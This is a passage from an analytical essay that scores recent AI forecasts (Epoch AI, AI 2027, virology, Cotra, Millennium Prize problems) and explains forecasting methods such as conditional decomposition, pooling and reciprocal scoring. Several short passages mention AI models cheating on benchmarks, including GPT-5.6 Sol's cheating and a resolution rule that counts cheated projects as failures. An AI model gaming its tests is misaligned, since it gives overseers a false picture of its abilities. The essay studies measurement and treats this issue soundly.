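The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI looked for reasons in the few dozen explanations forecasters had written. Some discussed how hard the benchmark was instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. This second group's mistake may have been about what developers would disclose rather than about the technology.

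The largest miss was on money. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster simply multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth rate, the error splits into two factors:

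result ÷ forecast = (true start ÷ assumed start) × (true growth ÷ assumed growth)

1.90 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

About half the error came from an outdated starting figure, and the rest came from underestimating growth. The same growth rate applied to the correct starting figure would have given $21.8 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion and later concluded that she must have reached that forecast by multiplying the survey's figure.

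The wording of another question made its result hard to interpret. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI helps non-experts. But the question depended on OpenAI's own rating, and a company can raise a rating as a precaution. Because the mid-2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, the forecasters may have underestimated OpenAI's caution instead.

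On this survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so good scores can't be used to determine when it will arrive. People in the two groups can forecast the same benchmark score and disagree about what it means. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for much later dates because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing workers.

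### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, appeared in April 2025 and describes AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with events up to the end of 2025. Overall, progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The choice affects how far the grade shifts the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the dangerous phase starts at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and at 84% after 25 months, in spring 2027. The AI Futures Project also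 expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves its own adjusted start to mid-2028.

Some of the shortfall arose because the scenario overestimated the pace of progress. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

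The worst score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial showing that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for early 2025 was too high, and they now think AI helped about as much in late 2025 as they had once believed it did at the start of the year. In a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributes the low score mostly to this revised estimate of the level of uplift rather than to its growth. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster believes AI speeds up research by 30% and expects 50% a year later. If the true figures are 10% and 30%, the forecaster predicted the 20-point growth correctly but gets a grade of zero, because AI has only just reached the 30% they thought it started from.

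The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error.

The people who wrote the scenario also graded it. They judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, which is harder to check than the numbers. They acknowledge that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. They also record a clear miss. The scenario had one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimate that the actual lead was at most two months.

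### Virology tests and laboratory work

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities.

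The institute says the experts underestimated current capabilities, but according to its summary, the achievement came in the months after the survey. The results do not show that any model could match the team when the experts answered. The experts were wrong by about five years or more, but it is unknown how much of that error came from not knowing what existing models could do and how much from misjudging the pace of progress.

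The experts had also estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI has now done so, but experts today may not put the risk at 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues later asked a different group about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median was again 0.3%.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help. They expected AI to raise novices' success in the laboratory, and it did not. The virologists were furthest off:

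| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Still, biology experts' forecasts were too low for a written test and too high for lab work, so raising all their forecasts of AI progress by the same factor would have made the lab forecasts worse.

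### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest published at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching 24 hours would take 2.3 doublings in eleven and a half months, or one every five months.

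By early March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

The new measurement alone did not justify so large a change. At Cotra's original pace, the remaining ten months allowed two more doublings, from 12 hours to 48. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the same calculation gives anything from 21 hours, slightly below the original forecast, to 264. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally either. Other evidence also supported a higher forecast. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

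In November, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had time horizons of about a working week, which suggests that the forecast of 24 hours was too low. The estimates are close to the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below 100 hours. METR used a new set of tasks, a change Cotra had expected in January.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular achievements, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing five of them by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that AI had met two of the easier targets, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably met a third, writing a simple interactive story. Organising a 100-guest wedding was still far off.

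Cotra had two AI models help with the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. Claude Fable answered that someone had probably used AI to do it without reporting it, and OpenAI's Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but left the question open, because success might take more set-up and money than anyone would want to put into a party.

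The mathematics forecast gave a 20% chance that AI would "from scratch, write a paper that could get published" in a top journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs, and Cotra was ready to count the target as met. Several people objected that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. The wording was ambiguous, but Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics and concluded that AI had met the target in spirit.

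One such ruling can change a forecaster's record. If the other nine forecasts turn out the way Cotra thought more likely, each gets a Brier score of 0.04. Her average over all ten is then 0.04 if the paper counts as a failure and 0.10 if it counts as a success, because that question would score 0.64.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching the targets 30 to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. Cotra did not automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme events, such as the 10% chance of fully automated AI research, because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but slowing down Cotra's forecasts for 2026 in response would have made them less accurate.

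### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. Those with high forecasts often cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. Sceptics argued that the problems needed deep new ideas that current AI could not supply.

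AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the solution on 8 September 2026, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, followed on 20 November. The second proof surprised even mathematicians who had followed the autumn's results. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had already called a weaker result in October a colossal shock. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) quotes him as saying the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

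But neither proof has resolved LEAP's question yet. Reynolds explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute's rules require that the solution be published, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. For the only problem solved before 2026, the institute's decision came seven years after publication. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

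Dan Mayland, the superforecaster Reynolds interviewed, had noticed the two-year wait. He gave only 2% for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, but 40% for 2030. The table shows the forecasts' Brier scores if Clay has not accepted a solution by the deadline, and the scores they would get if the question had been only whether AI would find a proof.

| Forecast | Clay has not accepted a solution | AI has found a proof |
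|---|---|---|
| Experts, 10% by 2027 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Experts, 20% by 2030 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Mayland, 40% by 2030 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

For 2027, Mayland's careful reading would earn him an almost perfect score under the written rule and a terrible one under the other. The last column is not a fair test of his view of AI, because he was answering a different question and would have given a different number for this one. Some of the experts also relied on the two-year wait, so their 10% reflects their beliefs about a committee as well as about AI. It is strong evidence that the panel did not expect AI to win a prize soon, but weaker evidence about how soon it expected a proof.

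Other versions of the question drew different answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) doesn't require the AI to work alone, and 230 forecasters put the probability at 38% in late 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires both independent work and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median date in mid-2026 was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof might not qualify even after publication, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work.

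### What the scores leave open

The questions provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. In the 2022 tournament, the four AI outcomes in the table all depended on how quickly AI models improved. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If the outcomes could only all happen or all fail to happen, they would amount to a single question, and the ratio of the average probabilities would be only 2.5 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these two figures. The studies also overlap. Cotra and several AI Futures Project staff took part in the 2025 survey, and the same jump in mathematical ability affected both Cotra's forecasts and LEAP's question.

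The questions scored so far are also unrepresentative, because they had early deadlines and outcomes that someone could look up. In the 2025 survey, a question about AI's power to persuade people could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its risk ratings. If the effects that are hardest to define are also the hardest to predict, the published record will make forecasters look better than they are.

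Forecasters' short-term accuracy is not yet a good guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100. The scores are therefore no reason to prefer higher or lower estimates of that risk, though skill may still matter in making them.

Almost no forecasts of AI's large social effects have been scored. The 2025 survey had one question about public opinion, on what percentage of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Forecasts of company revenue were easier to score, but revenue measures what customers pay, not whether employment or living standards have changed. The tournament's questions on employment in rich countries and on software's share of the American economy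 resolve in 2030.

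## How forecasters work when the key quantity is disputed

Forecasters who can't settle what AI systems can do today can still give a probability. They usually list the possible answers, make a forecast for each, and weight each forecast by how likely its answer is.

### Splitting the question

If E is the event and C is a possible level of present capability, then

P(E) = Σ P(E|C) × P(C)

P(C) is the probability of that level, P(E|C) is a conditional forecast (the probability of E if C is true), and Σ means adding up over all the levels. Suppose the event is a destructive AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid within two years. These numbers are made up:

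| Present capability | Probability of this level | Chance of an attack at this level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| High | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 12% |

Someone who considered only the most likely level would estimate 2%. Two-thirds of the 12% comes from a level that the forecaster thinks is only 20% likely to be right.

The table also helps people find out what they disagree about. The forecast rises to about 16% if someone moves ten points of probability from "low" to "high", or if they instead raise the chance of an attack at the high level from 40% to 60%. Better tests of the model could settle a dispute about the first change but not the second, which depends on attackers and defenders. Splitting a forecast by capability adds little if the event is about equally likely at every level, which is roughly what the economists'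 survey found for growth.

The list of levels has to include the true one. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that for AI it often doesn't, since observers generally failed to foresee the rise of large language models. A forecaster can reserve a few per cent of probability for "something else", but then has to guess how likely the event is in a situation nobody has described.

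The differences between the rows, like those between the LEAP panel's forecasts under slow and rapid progress, are not estimates of cause and effect. This doesn't affect the grid forecast, which only requires beliefs about each possible level, but it matters when the condition is something a government can choose. To estimate a policy's effect, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, would ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. Sarma and colleagues want more questions about the effects of choices, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular decision would change that chance.

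### What an evaluator's access is worth

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster asks how likely that evidence would be at each level of capability. Suppose an outside evaluator with full access would publish a worrying report 10% of the time if capability is low, 20% if it is middling and 30% if it is high. These likelihoods are in the ratio 1:2:3. Multiplying the old weights by them gives

(0.5 × 1) : (0.3 × 2) : (0.2 × 3) = 0.5 : 0.6 : 0.6

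which rescales to 29%, 35% and 35%. The forecast of an attack rises from 12% to about 18%.

If the company redacts the report, or the evaluator saw too little to word it precisely, the same worrying sentences might appear 40 percentage points more often at every level, for reasons unrelated to capability. The likelihoods would then be 50%, 60% and 70%, a ratio of only 1:1.2:1.4.

| | Low | Middle | High | Forecast |
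|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| After a full-access report (1:2:3) | 29% | 35% | 35% | 18% |
| After a redacted report (1:1.2:1.4) | 44% | 32% | 25% | 14% |

If an equally honest evaluator with less access reaches the same conclusion, the forecast moves by two points instead of six, because the report depends less on the model's actual capability. Readers can test any published finding by asking how likely it would have been to appear if capability were low. Selective publication also weakens evidence, because it makes what gets published depend less on actual capability.

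Nobody can measure these likelihoods, so a careful forecaster tries several sets and reports how much the resulting probability changes. Double-counting evidence is easier to avoid. A forecaster who reads five news stories about the full-access report and updates on each as if it were new evidence would end at 35%.

### Proxies with different faults

In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* checked several proxies: benchmark indices, METR's time horizons, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of renting chips. Todd favoured revenue, which is hard to game because customers have to pay. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

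The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If OpenAI starts with four units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold each year, while Anthropic starts with one and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. The rate rises only because Anthropic's share of the total has grown.

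Revenue and benchmarks are useful together because they go wrong for different reasons. A model that cheats on a test raises its score without bringing in customers, and a company that wins customers from a rival doesn't raise anyone's benchmark scores. Proxies that share a fault add much less. If n proxies have errors of the same size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

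n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four proxies with unrelated errors count as four. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.2. Time horizons, the main capability indices and most programming benchmarks rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so all of them could rise together while models made little progress on other work. A measure that people judge, such as the Remote Labor Index, is a better check on that fault than another programming test.

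It can be hard to tell when two estimates rely on the same data. Todd compared two versions of Epoch AI's capability index. Claude Mythos Preview was on trend in one, but in Anthropic's version it represented six months of progress in two months. A commenter pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, which somebody had converted to Epoch AI's scale for one of them. The charts disagreed because of the conversion and were not two separate measurements.

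Proxies that used to move together can also diverge. Todd used the past relationship between Anthropic's index and METR's results to estimate that Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours. METR's figure was 3.1 hours.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how much independent evidence the public record contains. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and 52 of its 71 quantitative results (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Although the record includes 16 sources, it is as concentrated as if it had 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa calculates this figure by dividing one by the sum of the squares of each source's share of the results. The problem, which Costa doesn't blame on METR, is that no other organisation has a comparable series against which to estimate METR's errors.

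The gaps in the record also differ between open and closed systems. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have an estimate of the computing power used to train them, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no estimate of computing power. Only seven systems have both figures, so a forecast that links time horizons to computing power depends on those seven and on what their developers chose to disclose.

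Researchers can sometimes still learn from a test that has become too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that when several models all solve a problem, the transcripts of how they solved it help predict how well they will do on harder tasks. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, prediction errors in programming, cybersecurity and science were three to four times as large, so outsiders who see only the answers lose much of the benefit. The method also fails when the kind of task changes in certain ways.

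### Ranges and rival trends

Time horizons grow multiplicatively, and errors in estimating them are usually multiplicative too. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the current horizon is within a factor of four of 12 hours has a range of 3 to 48 hours, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, with two doublings either way. A range of 12 hours plus or minus 36 would have the same upper limit but include negative times.

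Working in doublings also makes it easy to add uncertainty about the pace. Estimates of the doubling time in use during 2026 ranged from about 105 to 165 days, or roughly 2.8 doublings a year, plus or minus 0.6. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty after a year is

√(2² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.1 doublings

The forecast is then 84 hours, with a range of about 20 to 360. Almost all of that range comes from not knowing the present horizon. The error from the pace grows every year and matches the error from the present horizon after a little over three years. Better measurement of current systems therefore helps most with forecasts for the next year or two.

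The true range is wider, because an error that makes the latest measurement too high also raises the estimate of the pace. A range based only on sampling error also leaves out the choice of method, and the three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gave results more than four doublings apart.

Even a new version of the same test can change the measured trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its old and new task sets. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast of when the time horizon will reach a given length should therefore state which task set it refers to.

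Forecasters also disagree about which trend will continue, and picking one hides that disagreement. Suppose the question is whether the time horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027. In November 2026 METR put the best models at about a week, or 40 hours. This illustration keeps the factor-of-four uncertainty from above:

| Trend | Doubling time | Weight | Central forecast | Chance of at least 167 hours |
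|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 3.6 months | 40% | 520 h | 92% |
| Pace returns to the trend since 2019 | 7 months | 40% | 150 h | 45% |
| Progress slows sharply | 14 months | 20% | 78 h | 18% |

The weighted average is 58%. Averaging the probabilities is appropriate here because at most one of the trends can be right. Averaging dates would be a mistake, because if one model gives 2027 and another gives 2030, the midpoint is a date that neither supports.

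The weights are judgements, although a forecaster can check how well each model would have predicted past results. The list may also be incomplete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale. It found that the best AI models improved by 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extended that trend to October 2028. It warns that the extrapolation ignores what drives progress, and that progress could slow down, or speed up if AI systems contribute to research.

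Models with a common origin shouldn't count as independent forecasts. METR's *Notes* include a model by Thomas Kwa with only eight parameters, in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It builds on the AI Futures Project's model, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between models built independently.

### A question that survives a broken benchmark

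"Will AI be able to do most freelance work by the end of 2027?" is a poor forecasting question. It doesn't define "most" or "able", and two honest judges could give different answers. Here is a version that a judge could use:

*Will an AI system that was on public sale by 31 December 2027 succeed on at least 70% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, under these rules?*

| Part of the question | Rule |
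|---|---|
| Version | Use the projects and scoring standard in force on 5 December 2026. |
| Main source | Use results that the index's maintainers publish by 31 March 2028. Developers' own results don't count. |
| Fallback | If the maintainers publish nothing, use Epoch AI's latest run of the same projects, or METR's if Epoch AI has none. |
| Cheating | A project on which the system cheated counts as a failure. If counting such projects as successes would change the answer, the judges decide. |
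| Judges | Three people without ties to a developer, whom the organiser names before forecasting opens, rule by majority and publish their reasons. |
| No answer | If there are no usable results, the question is void and nobody gets a score. |

The 70% threshold is within the range the test can measure. It is well above the best score in November 2026, which was 41.3%, but low enough that a system could clearly pass it. A 99% threshold would be a bad choice because a few faulty projects could put it out of reach. A question about a 100-hour time horizon would also be a bad choice for a task set whose longest task takes 30 hours, because the tasks are too short to measure it.

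The fallback uses the same projects because switching to another benchmark would require converting between the two scales. Detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 23 to 31 systems scored on both tests, assuming as much noise as in the comparisons Costa examined. The existing comparisons had six or seven.

The judges are there for disputes that the organiser didn't foresee, like the one over Cotra's forecast about a publishable mathematics paper.

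The rule for voiding a question can distort the record. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and the benchmark breaks, voiding the question, in 40% of the cases where AI reaches the threshold and 10% of the cases where it doesn't. Only 40% of the questions that get an answer will then resolve "yes". Organisers who often void questions about very capable systems will therefore make progress look slower than it is.

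A precise question also covers less than the idea behind it. A question about freelance projects, for example, provides little evidence about work that depends on colleagues or on knowing a company well. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a partial remedy, which is to ask several overlapping questions about one idea and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work, and forecasters can find a series of nearly identical questions dull.

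### Pooling forecasts

An organiser with many forecasts usually wants to combine them into one number. The simplest choice is the median. The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The organiser converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. In an example from *aggregating forecasts*, one person gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 99%. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, so the geometric mean is √(4 × 99), or about 19.9 to 1. That is a probability of 95.2%, compared with 89.5% from a plain average of the two probabilities.

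The methods differ most when somebody gives an extreme answer. The first row below has five forecasters, and each of the other rows changes one of them:

| Five forecasts | Median | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 10% | 19% | 12% |
| The lowest becomes 0.01% | 10% | 19% | 4% |
| The highest becomes 95% | 10% | 26% | 18% |

When one forecaster becomes almost certain that an event won't happen, the median of the group's forecasts may not change and the plain average barely falls, but the geometric mean can fall by nearly two-thirds. That sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has seen decisive evidence and harmful if they were careless. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero.

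*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, with the example of two experts who give 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds implies a probability of about 3%, while the plain average of their probabilities is 5.5%. If one of the experts is right and you have no idea which, 5.5% is correct, by the same formula as for the capability levels. The geometric mean suits forecasters who have each weighed all the considerations and differ in judgement. The median is safer when some answers may be careless.

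None of these methods shows whether the forecasters used the same evidence. Suppose three forecasters each start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each then sees evidence that triples the odds, so all three now say 25%. If they saw three independent pieces of evidence, someone who had all of them should multiply the starting odds by 27 and say 75%. If they all read the same METR report, the answer is still 25%. An organiser who treats shared evidence as independent will be much too confident.

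Some organisers push the pooled forecast away from 50%, because each forecaster lacks information that others have. One way to do this is to square the odds. In this example, that lowers the forecast from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 10% (1 to 9), which was the starting probability, even though every piece of evidence supported a higher one. An organiser who wants to strengthen a pooled forecast should push it away from the starting probability instead of from 50%.

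Costa's figures suggest that AI forecasters often rely on the same evidence, since so many of the public measurements come from one programme. A hundred forecasters who agree may mostly be repeating one measurement, so organisers should ask for their sources as well as their forecasts.

### Questions that may never resolve

Nobody will be able to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that if AI makes everyone immensely rich, a prize for predicting it will also be worth little, so forecasters have a reason to bet against that outcome.

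Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger rewards. If everyone expects the other team to do careful, honest work, each person's best guess about that team's median is also their best guess about the truth.

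Forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers can also agree without doing the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who each estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all said zero, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after serious modelling. Skipping the work is no longer a good strategy if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do it, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

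To test the idea, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions, on topics such as oil prices and the weather, whose answers would be known within a month. They told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, a second that prizes would depend on how closely they predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would be random. The groups' median errors, on a standardised scale where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Rewarding people for predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome, though the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates.

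Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that these participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of experts, not of a team like their own. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest. Karger and colleagues did use two matched teams of a dozen strong forecasters in a second study, on the effects of COVID-19 policies. The teams' estimates were fairly similar, but there was no true answer to compare them with.

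Sempere (2022) objects in *Better scoring rules* that reciprocal scoring resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by choosing the faces they expect others to choose. Forecasters therefore have a reason to predict mainstream opinion, even when they think it is wrong.

This problem is especially serious for AI because some of the best evidence is private. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding something, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But if the fact is an unreleased model's test result and each person has a 1% chance of learning it, the other team will miss it about 60% of the time, and someone who knows the result will usually do better by ignoring it.

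Peer prediction is an older method that tries to reward people for reporting unusual information. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it for product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience should still give the next buyer a 54% chance of having a good one. If the organiser paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, this buyer would do better to falsely report a good experience.

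Under peer prediction, the buyer reports only whether the experience was good or bad. The organiser works out what that report implies about another buyer's review: a 54% chance of a good one after a bad report, and 71% after a good report. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that this gives to what the other buyer actually says. For someone who had a bad experience, the expected scores are

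honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

A buyer scores higher by being honest, as long as the other buyer is also honest. But if all buyers agree to report a good experience whatever happens, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is even higher. Lehmann describes an experiment in which participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers like this, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. The organiser also has to know figures such as the 85% and 45%. For AI, that would mean knowing how often a dangerous model looks harmless to a tester.

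*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that a simpler scheme can work better than many forms of peer prediction. The organiser checks a few answers against a trusted source and pays a flat fee for the rest. For AI, the organiser could ask forecasters ten questions about an internal model, close the forecasts, and then have an evaluator with full access answer one chosen at random. Forecasters wouldn't know which one, so they would have to take all ten seriously.

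Spot checks can't help with questions about the distant future or extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still favour reciprocal scoring for these questions, arguing that even modest gains in knowledge over the next one to five years could save a great many lives. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and doesn't yet recommend them for policy or business, because evidence that they work is sparse and weak. A forecast from reciprocal scoring is best treated as a careful summary of expert opinion.

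### When better measurement is worth paying for

Some decisions are the same whichever side of the dispute is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules, however, make sense only if it arrives early, and waiting to help workers adjust only if it arrives late.

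A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any precaution, because some of the harm precautions do is hard to see. Nobody can count the inventions people never pursued because of a badly designed rule. They suggest that governments set triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself. Officials could argue about whether copying an existing program, as in MirrorCode, counts, so triggers need resolution criteria, like forecasting questions.

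The grid example shows how to calculate the dollar value of better measurement. Suppose the attack would cause $1 billion of damage and the government could prevent all of it by spending $150 million now. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 15%, so at 12% the government should not buy it.

A full-access report has a 17% chance of being worrying, given the likelihoods above. It would raise the forecast to 18%, and the government would then spend $150 million to avoid an expected loss of $182 million. The report is therefore worth up to

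0.17 × ($182 million − $150 million) ≈ $5.5 million

A worrying redacted report would raise the forecast only to 14%, still below 15%. The government would do the same thing whatever the report contained, so the report is worth nothing for this decision. A perfect measurement of present capability would be worth $50 million, because it has a 20% chance of revealing the high level, where the precaution saves $250 million on average.

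The price of the precaution matters as much as the quality of the evidence. Below $20 million, the government should buy it even if capability is low, and above $400 million it shouldn't buy it even if capability is high. At those prices, measuring capability can't change the decision. At $130 million, the redacted report would be enough to change the decision and worth about $5 million, compared with $9 million for the full report.

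The measurement also has to be finished before the decision is made. For a government with only a few weeks to decide, a rough test would be more useful than a trial as slow as the one with laboratory novices.
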